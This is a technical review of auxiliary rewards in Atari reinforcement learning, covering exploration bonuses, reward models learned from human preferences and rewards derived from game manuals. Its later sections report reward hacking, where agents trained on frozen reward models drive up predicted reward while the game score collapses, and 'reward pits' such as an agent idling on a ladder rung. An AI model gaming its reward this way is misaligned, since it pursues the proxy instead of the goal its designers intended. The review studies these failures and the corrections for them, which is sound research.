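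*Prediction-error curiosity* instead rewards the agent for transitions it predicts poorly. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), a version from 2017, a neural network condenses each screen into a short list of numbers, its features. A second network learns to infer the agent's action from the features before and after it, which favours features that the agent can influence. A third network predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The bonus is the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, so it fades as the agent repeats a transition and the prediction improves.

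*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which bases its bonus on an artificial prediction problem. A target network with fixed random parameters converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains on the screens the agent visits to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the squared error between the two networks' outputs. The numbers are meaningless, but the predictor makes smaller errors on screens like those it has already trained on.

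Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. The test also addressed the objection that the predictor might learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, which would make the bonus vanish even for states the agent had never seen. With ordinary training, the predictor did not generalise that far.

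### The noisy television

Curiosity fails when part of the environment is random. In one thought experiment, an agent exploring a maze finds a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next image, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching.

Suppose the network must predict a coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, so more experience doesn't reduce the error. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 per step forever has a discounted value of 25. Unless β is small, the agent will prefer the bonus to a single reward of 1 at the exit of the maze.

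Burda and colleagues observed the same failure in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game used *sticky actions*, in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. An agent given a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen learned to move back and forth between the rooms. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497.

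RND avoids this problem because the target's output is a fixed function of the screen, which the predictor can in principle learn exactly. Static is still a problem in practice because every image of it is new and the predictor needs many examples before its error falls.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose rewarding improvement in prediction rather than error. In their method, *learning progress monitoring*, one network predicts the next screen and a second network estimates how large an error the previous version of the first would have made. The bonus is

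log(expected error before the last update) − log(error now)

For the coin toss, the error is 0.25 before and after an update, so the bonus is zero. If an update reduces the error on a learnable transition from 0.25 to 0.05, the bonus is log 5, or about 1.6. The bonus returns to zero once the network has nothing more to learn about that transition. The formula uses the expected earlier error because a comparison with a single earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the network has learned something.

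Hou and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, with and without an artificial television that replaced the screen with a random photograph whenever the agent chose an idle action. Their agent scored highest in four of the six conditions. This noise lowered its score by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders, while the method that had scored highest there without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent began to earn substantial rewards within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

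In a simulated task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, an agent rewarded for learning progress explored less without noise than one rewarded for disagreement among several predictors, covering 77 per cent of the states against 91 per cent. With noise, it explored more, covering 67 per cent against 61 per cent. Learning progress also still measures novelty rather than performance on the task, so an agent can earn the bonus by learning to predict a decorative animation that has no effect on the score.

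### Gains on Montezuma's Revenge

The first large success for bonuses came in 2016, when an agent with pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and reached 6,600 points in its best game. Burda and colleagues later compared RND with two other agents, training all three with the PPO learning algorithm, in most cases for 1.97 billion frames. RND averaged 8,152 points and occasionally finished the first level. The agent without a bonus averaged 2,497 points, and an average human player scores 4,753.

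Results on five other games with rare rewards were more mixed. RND scored 1,859 in Venture, compared with 0 for the agent without a bonus, and 8,666 in Private Eye, compared with 105. The two agents had similar scores in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! neither found any positive reward.

Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with the score hidden. In the best configuration, four out of five runs reached 6,700 points at their peak, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. These agents earned points because reaching unseen rooms requires picking up keys and opening doors, which the game also rewards with points. Their scores were not consistently high, since the bonus does not reward repeating an action that is no longer novel.

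Near the end of the level, RND's novelty bonus no longer reliably leads the agent to success. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key opens any door but works only once. To finish, the agent must leave two easily reached doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

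### Results across the Atari games

Evidence from a wider range of games is much less favourable. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) compared an early prediction-error bonus with three other exploration methods, and the bonus gave the best learning curves on 7 of 14 games. Later studies of individual bonuses often changed the learning algorithm, the length of training and the bonus together, which made it hard to tell what had caused an improvement.

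Ali Taïga and colleagues removed this confusion by using one learning algorithm throughout: Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games. Their baseline was *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes the action it rates highest but occasionally acts at random, eventually on 1 per cent of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two versions of pseudo-counts all averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline. On the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and in Gravitar they did worse.

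The scores after 50 million frames show how much the effect varied:

| Game | No bonus (ε-greedy) | Pseudo-counts (CTS version) | ICM | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,790 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 949 | 12,156 | 320 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 951 | 991 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,435 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 5,037 |
| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 61 | 62 |

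Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised performance on a few and lowered it by a similar amount on others, possibly because researchers usually tune the weight β on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two bonuses on five easier games, but the overall result stayed the same. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

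The learning algorithm may explain part of the discrepancy with earlier work. Rainbow stores past experience and trains more often on the transitions it predicted badly, so it can learn a lot from a reward it has seen only a few times. On Venture, for example, PPO scored zero without a bonus, which made RND look essential, but Rainbow without a bonus reached 1,460 points in a fraction of the frames.

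The most consistent gains came from NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the agent's network and uses no bonus. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), attributes this to the agent still maximising the environment reward itself.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with PPO on 61 games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated a 0.49 probability that an agent with RND would outscore one without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). RND helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but did substantial harm in James Bond, an action game whose rewards are easy to find.

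The James Bond result, however, depends on β, the weight on the bonus. When Chen and colleagues varied β, a larger value substantially improved RND's score in James Bond, but a similar value lowered it in Yars' Revenge. No single value worked in every game, and how hard a game was to explore did not reliably predict its best value.

Their own method adjusts the weight during training. It trains one policy on the score alone and another on the score plus the bonus, and it requires the second policy to earn at least as much score as the first. It gives the score more weight when the second policy falls behind and less when that policy pulls ahead. The probability of beating an agent without a bonus rose to 0.65. The bonus changed only in its weight, so much of the earlier damage came from giving it too much or too little influence at a given moment.

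### Agent57 and the 78 billion frames

Agent57, the agent with 32 policies that weight a novelty bonus differently, was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common Atari benchmark. Its bonus has two parts:

bonus = novelty within the episode × lifetime novelty

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues computed lifetime novelty with RND and kept it between 1 and 5. The within-episode part of the bonus compares the current screen with others from the same episode and resets when a new episode begins. Agent57's bonus therefore never fades completely. Even after years of simulated play, when lifetime novelty has fallen to its minimum of 1, the agent still earns a bonus for visiting the same rooms in each new episode. Some of its policies give the bonus little or no weight, which keeps the agent from being stuck with it.

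Agent57 passed the human score on 51 of the 57 games within 5 billion frames. It needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Skiing is difficult because its reward is delayed, so that figure is little evidence about exploration. R2D2, the learning system Agent57 builds on, also beat the human score in Skiing without an exploration bonus once its discount factor was 0.9999. A variant of R2D2 that chose among several discount factors, also without the bonus, beat the human score on 54 games and had a higher average score than Agent57. The bonus therefore did more to get Agent57 past the human score on every game than to improve its typical performance.

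Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, greatly reduced the experience required. They kept Agent57's bonus but changed how the agent learns, partly by updating all 32 policies from every piece of experience, where Agent57 had updated only the policy that collected it. Their agent passed the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames. In Skiing it needed roughly 108 million frames, 721 times fewer than Agent57.

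### Changes in final behaviour

A bonus can also change what the agent does at the end of training. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often interacted with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that these moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

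Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a simpler example, a 15 × 15 room containing one coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that maximises the environment reward walks straight to the coin. If a large enough novelty bonus is added, the policy instead gets no environment reward, because it avoids the coin to prolong the episode and visits every other square for the bonus.

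Villalobos-Arias and colleagues measured such changes in 2025 experiments on small grid games. They recorded how often each fully trained agent occupied each square and added up the absolute differences from an agent trained without a bonus. The sum runs from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for patterns with no overlap. For a bonus based on visit counts, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.62 across four games. Two agents trained without any bonus would also differ somewhat, so these figures overstate the effect of the bonus.

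Several of the bonuses helped in an empty room, where they led to more direct routes than training without a bonus. But in a game where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, an agent trained with a bonus for unpredictable actions went efficiently to the red door and ignored the blue one. In a game with four rooms, agents with that bonus or with ICM spent too much time searching rooms that didn't contain the goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues expect some of these differences to shrink with longer training, at least for bonuses that fade.

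### The best reward for a limited agent

If a reward that ignores the goal can improve results, the designer's goal may not be the best thing to give the agent as a reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg made this into a formal problem in 2009 and 2010. They separate the designer's measure of success, F, from the reward r that the agent learns from. The *optimal reward* is

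r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of this agent learning and acting with reward r, and E averages over the environments the agent may face. The designer thus chooses r by its consequences, and r doesn't have to resemble F.

The five-state corridor from the discussion of shaping shows how the answer depends on the agent. The designer wants the agent to reach state 4. With only the designer's reward, an agent that looks one step ahead and picks at random between equally good actions wanders until it reaches state 3. It takes an average of 10 steps to get from state 0 to the goal. With an extra 0.3 for every step right, the same agent always goes right and arrives in 4 steps.

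Unlike the short-sighted agent, an agent that plans far ahead with γ = 0.9 walks straight to the goal with the designer's reward. With the extra 0.3, it steps back and forth forever, as in the earlier example. The bonus that keeps this agent from the goal is as good as any reward can be for the short-sighted agent.

An agent that already knew its environment and could plan without limit would gain nothing from a reward other than F, because it could do no better than maximise F directly. The optimal reward differs from F to compensate for limits such as a short planning horizon, imperfect memory or too little experience. In one experiment by Singh and co-workers, success depended only on how often a simulated animal was not hungry, but the animal could eat only when it was not thirsty. The best reward function also took thirst into account, which helped the animal learn to drink even though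 drinking had no value of its own under F.

### Rewards learned from their effect on the score

Singh and co-workers found good rewards in small tasks by trying many candidates, which is impractical for a reward with thousands of parameters. In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed a gradient method for learning a planning agent's reward. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh extended the idea to policy-gradient learners in 2018.

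Their agent has policy parameters θ and a learned auxiliary reward with its own parameters η. Training alternates between two updates. The agent first improves its policy on the environment reward plus the learned reward:

θ′ = θ + α · ∇_θ J_total(θ)

J_total is the expected return from both rewards together, the gradient ∇_θ gives the direction in which small changes to θ raise it fastest, and α sets the size of the change. The new policy θ′ depends on η, because a different learned reward would have pushed the policy in a different direction. The agent then changes η to raise J_env, the return that the new policy earns from the environment alone. The chain rule gives the direction:

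∇_η J_env(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_env(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The last factor measures how a change in the learned reward would have altered the new policy, and the one before it measures how that alteration would affect the environment return. Suppose a higher learned reward for jumping would have made the agent jump more often. The update then increases that reward if more jumping raises the score and decreases it if more jumping lowers the score.

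Zheng, Oh and Singh added this learned reward to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and compared it with A2C trained on the game score alone. The learned reward improved performance on most but not all of the Atari games they tried.

Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward uses the score, but it isn't an estimate of the score. Training never compares the learned reward for a state with what that state is worth. The update adjusts the reward only to improve the next version of the policy, so the reward's values may suit one stage of training and not another. If the agent already jumps whenever it should, a higher reward for jumping no longer improves the policy, and nothing in the training keeps that reward accurate.

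### Useful for learning and faithful to the goal

A reward's usefulness for learning depends on the agent, the environment and the amount of training, while its fidelity depends only on how it compares with the true reward. The score in Montezuma's Revenge is the true reward, so its fidelity is perfect, but an agent that explores at random learns little from it. The RND bonus helps that agent reach a higher score, but the bonus alone gives more reward for risky maneuvers around a skull than for a safe, familiar route to the exit.

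The difference matters most when the agent becomes more capable or the environment reward disappears. A more capable agent gets closer to the goal if it optimises a faithful reward, but it stops finishing the task if it optimises the corridor's 0.3 bonus, even though that bonus worked very well for training a weaker agent. A learned reward model can help by describing the task or only by guiding learning, and the agent's score alone isn't enough to tell which.

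## Reward models learned from human preferences on Atari games

Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained agents on seven Atari games without showing them the score. The only reward came from a model fitted to human comparisons of short clips. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained this way beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They also examined the reward models themselves and found faults that the agents' scores had not revealed.

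### How the 2017 experiment worked

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent played the game and trained on the current reward model's output with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's play and sent them to a human judge. The reward model trained on the judgements collected so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The model took the last four frames of the screen as input and returned one number, so the agent received a reward at every step, even when the game awarded no points.

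The judges were contractors instructed to play each game for five minutes before they began. They picked the clip in which better things happened, called a tie, or skipped the pair if they couldn't tell. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and a judgement took three to five seconds. The 5,500 comparisons for one game took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage of the time, compared with about $25 for computing. The clips covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about half a per cent.

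The first 500 comparisons used an untrained agent's play. The rest came at a decreasing rate during training, so the reward model could learn about new kinds of behaviour as the agent developed them.

Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score because an Atari agent could in theory read it off the screen. They also covered the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended, because such signals reveal part of the task.

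Christiano and colleagues used a simulated judge as a control. Its *synthetic labels* were based only on points, so they contain no human mistakes or opinions about good play. They also trained other agents with A2C on the score itself. They averaged three runs for each of these conditions, but had only one run per game with human labels.

### Results on the seven games

In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the game score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels learned more slowly but eventually came close. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never matched agents trained on the score, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and reached 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

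Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40 per cent smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because contractors made mistakes, judged the same run differently from one another, and labelled in bursts, which concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the game. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

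The judges could also teach a goal that the game does not reward. OpenAI's blog post about the experiment, *Learning from human preferences*, gives an example from Enduro. With about 1,300 comparisons, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. Such an agent would fail by the game's score even though it did what its judges wanted, so the score is a fair test of a reward model only when the judges are trying to teach the agent to score well.

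### What the Enduro result can separate

In the ordinary version of Enduro, the human judges' instructions were to favour passing cars and to mark down being passed. A2C rarely passes a car while exploring at random, so it has few successes to learn from. The judges tended to reward any progress towards passing, and Christiano and colleagues credit this informal shaping for the agent's success. The agent's results were comparable to those of DQN, a different algorithm, trained on the game score.

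Ibarz and colleagues later trained a version of DQN on synthetic labels, which adds a useful combination:

| Learning algorithm | Source of reward | Result in Enduro |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | Game score | Learned with difficulty |
| A2C | Synthetic labels | About 0 points |
| A2C | Human labels | Better than A2C on the game score |
| DQN | Game score | Comparable to A2C on human labels |
| DQN | Synthetic labels | 1,400 to 1,600 points |

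A2C succeeded when the reward model was trained on human labels but not when it was trained on synthetic ones. Both reward models gave a reward at every step, so a dense signal alone was not enough. The content of the human judgements mattered, though the evidence for this is a single run.

With synthetic labels, DQN learned Enduro and A2C didn't. Comparisons based on the score therefore gave enough information to learn the game, at least for a suitable agent. The policy and the reward model depend on each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to A2C's failure. For example, an agent that never passes a car produces no clips of passing to label. Ibarz and colleagues also used somewhat more labels than the original study and a stronger form of DQN.

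These comparisons cannot show that the human reward model described Enduro better than the score did, because the score is the true reward here. The reward model may have ranked all kinds of driving correctly, or it may have rewarded closing in on the next car and so given A2C the particular help it needed. Either would have raised the score. The account by Knox and colleagues, in which judges respond to good decisions rather than to points, also fits the result. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the reward model's output or training a new agent on it.

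### A learned reward that beat the true reward in robotics

Christiano and colleagues saw a smaller gain on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. Agents trained with 700 synthetic labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and those trained with 1,400 slightly outperformed them. A program produced these labels, so human insight cannot explain the gain. Sparse rewards cannot explain it either, because the true reward in these tasks already depended on distances, positions and speeds at every step.

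They suggest that the learned reward was perhaps slightly better shaped, since the fitting procedure gives positive reward to any behaviour that high reward usually follows. They did not test this separately, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose an agent scores one point on step 20 of a 25-step clip. One reward model gives 1 at step 20, and another gives 0.05 at each of the first 20 steps. Both give the clip a total of 1, and the label constrains only the total, so both models fit it equally well. The second model rewards the agent before it scores, which may speed up learning.

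The second model is also flawed, because an agent that repeats the approach for 25 steps without scoring collects 1.25 in reward, more than it would get for the point. Clips that end just before the point would correct this error, but only if the few thousand labelled pairs include enough of them.

Human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones on one robotics task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to walk to the right. The human judges had instructions to prioritize standing upright. The task's own reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the judges' preference for it was more useful.

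### Preferences combined with demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues kept the same kind of reward model but trained the agent with DQfD, a descendant of DQN that also learns from recordings of an expert. A professional game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent started by imitating these episodes and kept them in its memory throughout training. Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiment, and the other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. Label budgets ranged from 1,133 comparisons to 6,800, which is about nine hours of human work.

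Agents trained from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. All the runs without demonstrations used synthetic labels, which may explain this. The labeling program declares a tie when neither clip in a pair contains any points, and an agent that never finds a reward produces mostly such pairs. In Hero, extra labels did not help without demonstrations. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

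Adding preferences improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where it made performance much worse. Automatically labeling demonstration clips as better than clips of the agent's early play remedied this, and also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

The table gives scores for agents trained with 6,800 synthetic labels, demonstrations and automatic labels. The true-reward scores come from an earlier study of DQfD, so small differences mean little.

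| Game | DQfD on learned reward | DQfD on true reward | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

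The learned reward did better in Pong and Private Eye but much worse in Enduro, which supports the view that the 2017 Enduro result depended on A2C's weakness.

The gap in Seaquest arose because the agent never learned to surface its submarine when it needed air. The synthetic labels included a small penalty for the end of a game, but the agent could offset it by spending more time shooting. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, since 10 points against 11 gives the same label as 10 against 100. The reward model therefore undervalued the large reward for bringing divers to the surface. According to OpenAI, the 2017 agents trained with human feedback did learn to value oxygen. Their judges had been told that running out of air was very bad.

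### Human shaping and reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether human judges, who can see which way the agent ought to go, help most in games that are hard to explore. They compared contractors' labels with synthetic ones, using the version of their method with demonstrations. Human labels did better only in BeamRider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

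The judges' labels show that they tried to guide exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the learned reward traps the agent in repetitive, unproductive behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge the judges also punished deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

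Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe two of the traps from this study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbs to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stays there. In Private Eye, a suspect hides behind a window, and the agent mostly paces back and forth underneath it without going after him. They argue that people prefer clips that end in a promising position because they expect points to follow. The usual fitting method doesn't account for this, so it treats the expected points as a reward for being in that position.

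In their small model, a little of this is enough to cause trouble. The agent waits in an ordinary state and at each step has, say, a 1 in 100 chance of reaching an intermediate state. That state subtracts 1 point but leads directly to the goal, which gives, say, 20 points and returns the agent to the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

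Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 point for the intermediate state instead of −1. A full round earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

The exact optimal advantage would not cause this, because it gives a negative reward for standing still when a better action is available. A reward for being in a valuable state rewards the agent again at every step while it stays there. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest where the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay in a promising state indefinitely. The ladder fits this description. In Enduro, a car that keeps gaining on the one ahead will soon pass it, which may be why rewarding progress did no harm there.

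### Checking the reward model against the score

According to Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward may score badly for any of four reasons. The reward model may not fit its labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the judges may make mistakes, or the judges may want something other than a high score. Synthetic labels rule out the last two, so comparing synthetic labels with human labels helps to identify the cause.

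Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss that any model could reach. This minimum is above zero because a tie between two clips always gives a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. The loss came fairly close to the minimum in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro it was more than four times the minimum. Points in Enduro come so steadily that two almost identical clips often differ by one point, and the reward model missed many of these differences. It did learn that crashes are bad, which was enough for good driving.

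When most pairs are ties, a reward model can also have a loss near the minimum without having learned anything. If 90 per cent of pairs are ties, the lowest possible loss is about 0.62. A model that predicts a tie every time has a loss of 0.69, only 11 per cent higher.

A more informative test compared the learned reward directly with the true reward, the game score. Ibarz and colleagues added up both rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps played by successfully trained agents. They plotted each stretch as a point, with the true reward on one axis and the learned reward on the other. If the two rewards differ only in scale and zero point, all the points fall on a straight line.

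Reward models from synthetic labels did reasonably well in most games, and better over 1,000 steps than over 25. The models from human labels varied more:

- In Enduro, the human reward model agreed well with the score, especially over long stretches.
- In Qbert, it did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but these errors mattered little over 1,000 steps. Hero showed a similar pattern.
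- In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, it did not agree with the score, in line with the judges' different priorities.

Ibarz and colleagues found that their human judges had mislabelled between 5 and 10 per cent of pairs. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they corrupted some synthetic labels. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but substantially worsened performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so both mistakes and different priorities contributed to the poor result there.

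The Enduro plot is the best available evidence that human judgements can produce a faithful reward model for that game, but it comes from a different experiment than the 2017 result, and its agent had also seen demonstrations. All the plots cover only what a successful agent does, so they show little about how the reward model rates behaviour that the agent avoids.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

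Ibarz and colleagues then tested the reward models on behaviour that the original agents had not shown. They took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should have had the easier task, because the original agent had started with a mostly untrained reward model.

The new agent did much worse than agents trained with continuing feedback in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and it did not do significantly better in any game. As training went on, the reward it earned from the reward model rose steeply while its game score collapsed. The collapse was due to reward hacking rather than a failure to learn.

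Ibarz and colleagues link the loopholes to timing. The reward models matched the score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late. The reward in the earlier example, which was spread over the approach to a point, is mistimed in this way. Mistiming could also explain traps that arise with synthetic labels, which reflect only the points in the clip, not expectations about what comes next.

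The original agents had avoided lasting reward hacking because labelling continued while they learned. When an agent began to exploit an error in the reward model, the judge soon saw clips of the new behaviour and rated them lower. Still, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

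The Private Eye results show that an agent can score well even when its final reward model doesn't describe the game reliably. With continuing feedback, the agent scored 52,000, more than the agent trained on the true reward, but the finished reward model worked poorly for training a new agent. The original agent had succeeded because of a series of corrections, each suited to what it was doing at the time.

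Christiano and colleagues had already seen a milder failure when they gathered all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. They explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so early labels capture only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably misses the ball far more often than it scores, so the reward model learns much more from its clips about losing points than about winning them.

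### Atari results since 2018

Most research on learning from preferences has moved to other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the method, describes how reward models grew from a tool for solving reinforcement-learning problems into a general approach to studying alignment. Outside language models, *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, tests its reward models on simulated walking robots, maze navigation and robot-arm tasks, using labels collected from people in advance.

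Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train the policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They argue that reward models are better treated as "semi-quantitative evaluation tools" than as perfect stand-ins for the true reward. They assume that a judge considers both the reward in a clip and the return that the current policy is likely to earn afterwards. This assumption accounts for the expectations that Marklund and colleagues blame for the ladder trap. Their experiments in *SP3O* cover simulated robots and a language model.

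Researchers still occasionally use Atari. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game, for a total of 750 per game, compared with 5,500 in 2017. The agent learned *offline*, from recorded play, without playing the game itself. The method selects the pairs of clips for people to compare that would best help determine which policy is optimal. It also lowers the discount factor where several estimates of an action's value disagree, which limits the damage from errors in the learned reward.

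The agent beat four other preference-based methods on all five games. It scored 257 in Breakout, against 154 for the next best method, and 13,535 in Qbert, against 8,294. The margins were smaller in Pong, Seaquest and Asterix. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017 and 2018, because an offline agent's performance depends heavily on the quality of the recorded play. Learning from recordings also gives an agent less opportunity to discover loopholes in the reward model, so good scores here are weaker evidence of the model's fidelity than good scores from a new agent that was free to explore.

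## Auxiliary rewards from game manuals and language models

Written instructions are another source of auxiliary rewards. The 2017 experiment with human preferences needed about five hours of new human judgements per game, whereas most Atari games already came with a manual that explains the aim. In *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023), Yue Wu, Yewen Fan and colleagues used language models to turn the manuals of four games into rewards. In three of the games, agents scored far higher with these rewards when the game gave the score only at the end, but not when it gave points on the usual schedule.

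### Step-by-step instructions in Montezuma's Revenge

Earlier attempts to use language focused on Montezuma's Revenge, where the game's own reward is too rare to learn from. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a policy-gradient algorithm closely related to A2C, scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. The agent got farther when it was rewarded for reaching hand-picked places in the first room.

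Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-picked places with sentences such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". They had online workers write instructions for 2,708 three-second clips of human play, and 6,870 of these instructions were usable. They then trained a network to estimate the probability p that an instruction matches what the agent has done. The network's only information about the agent is the share of time the agent has spent on each action, such as 30 per cent on "left" and 20 per cent on "jump".

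The potential is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, p − (1 − p). If another jump raises p from 0.70 to 0.75, the potential rises from 0.4 to 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives an auxiliary reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. This is potential-based shaping, so by the 1999 theorem a misread instruction cannot change which policy is optimal. But the potential depends on the agent's past actions, so the theorem applies only if the state includes them.

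Goyal and colleagues tested the reward on 15 tasks, each with a fixed start, a fixed goal and an environment reward of 1 for reaching it. Over 500,000 training steps, PPO agents succeeded in 1,529 episodes on average with the language reward and in 903 without it. That is a 69 per cent gain, although the paper reports 60 per cent. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks, slower in one and no different in three. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023) extended the network in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and reported more frequent success on average, again over 15 tasks in this game.

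Goyal and colleagues also examined the reward itself by calculating how strongly the network's output correlated with the share of each action during training. In one task with simple descriptions, only the "down" action had a positive correlation, and most other actions had a strong negative one. This tests whether the reward matches the wording of the instruction, but not whether a higher reward means that the agent is closer to the goal.

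### How Read and Reward uses a manual

Writing step-by-step instructions requires already knowing how to reach the goal, whereas a game manual describes the aim and the dangers but leaves the moves to the player. Read and Reward, the method in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, first shortens the manual, because two or three pages were too long for its language models and much of the text was irrelevant.

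RoBERTa, a small language model trained to answer questions by copying passages from a text, shortens the manual. It searches for answers to four general questions: what the objective is, how to succeed, how to score and who the enemies are. A word-frequency measure then selects ten important objects in the manual, and RoBERTa searches for a passage on what happens when the player hits each one. The answers form a short summary.

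A larger question-answering model, Macaw, uses the summary to answer a new question about each object: should you hit it if you want to win? It rates "yes" and "no", and the higher-rated answer is used. During play, a simple program tracks a box around each object and registers a hit whenever an object's box overlaps the player's. Each hit adds 5 to the reward if the answer for that object is "yes" and subtracts 5 if it is "no". The answers depend only on the manual and the object, so the language models need to run only once per object.

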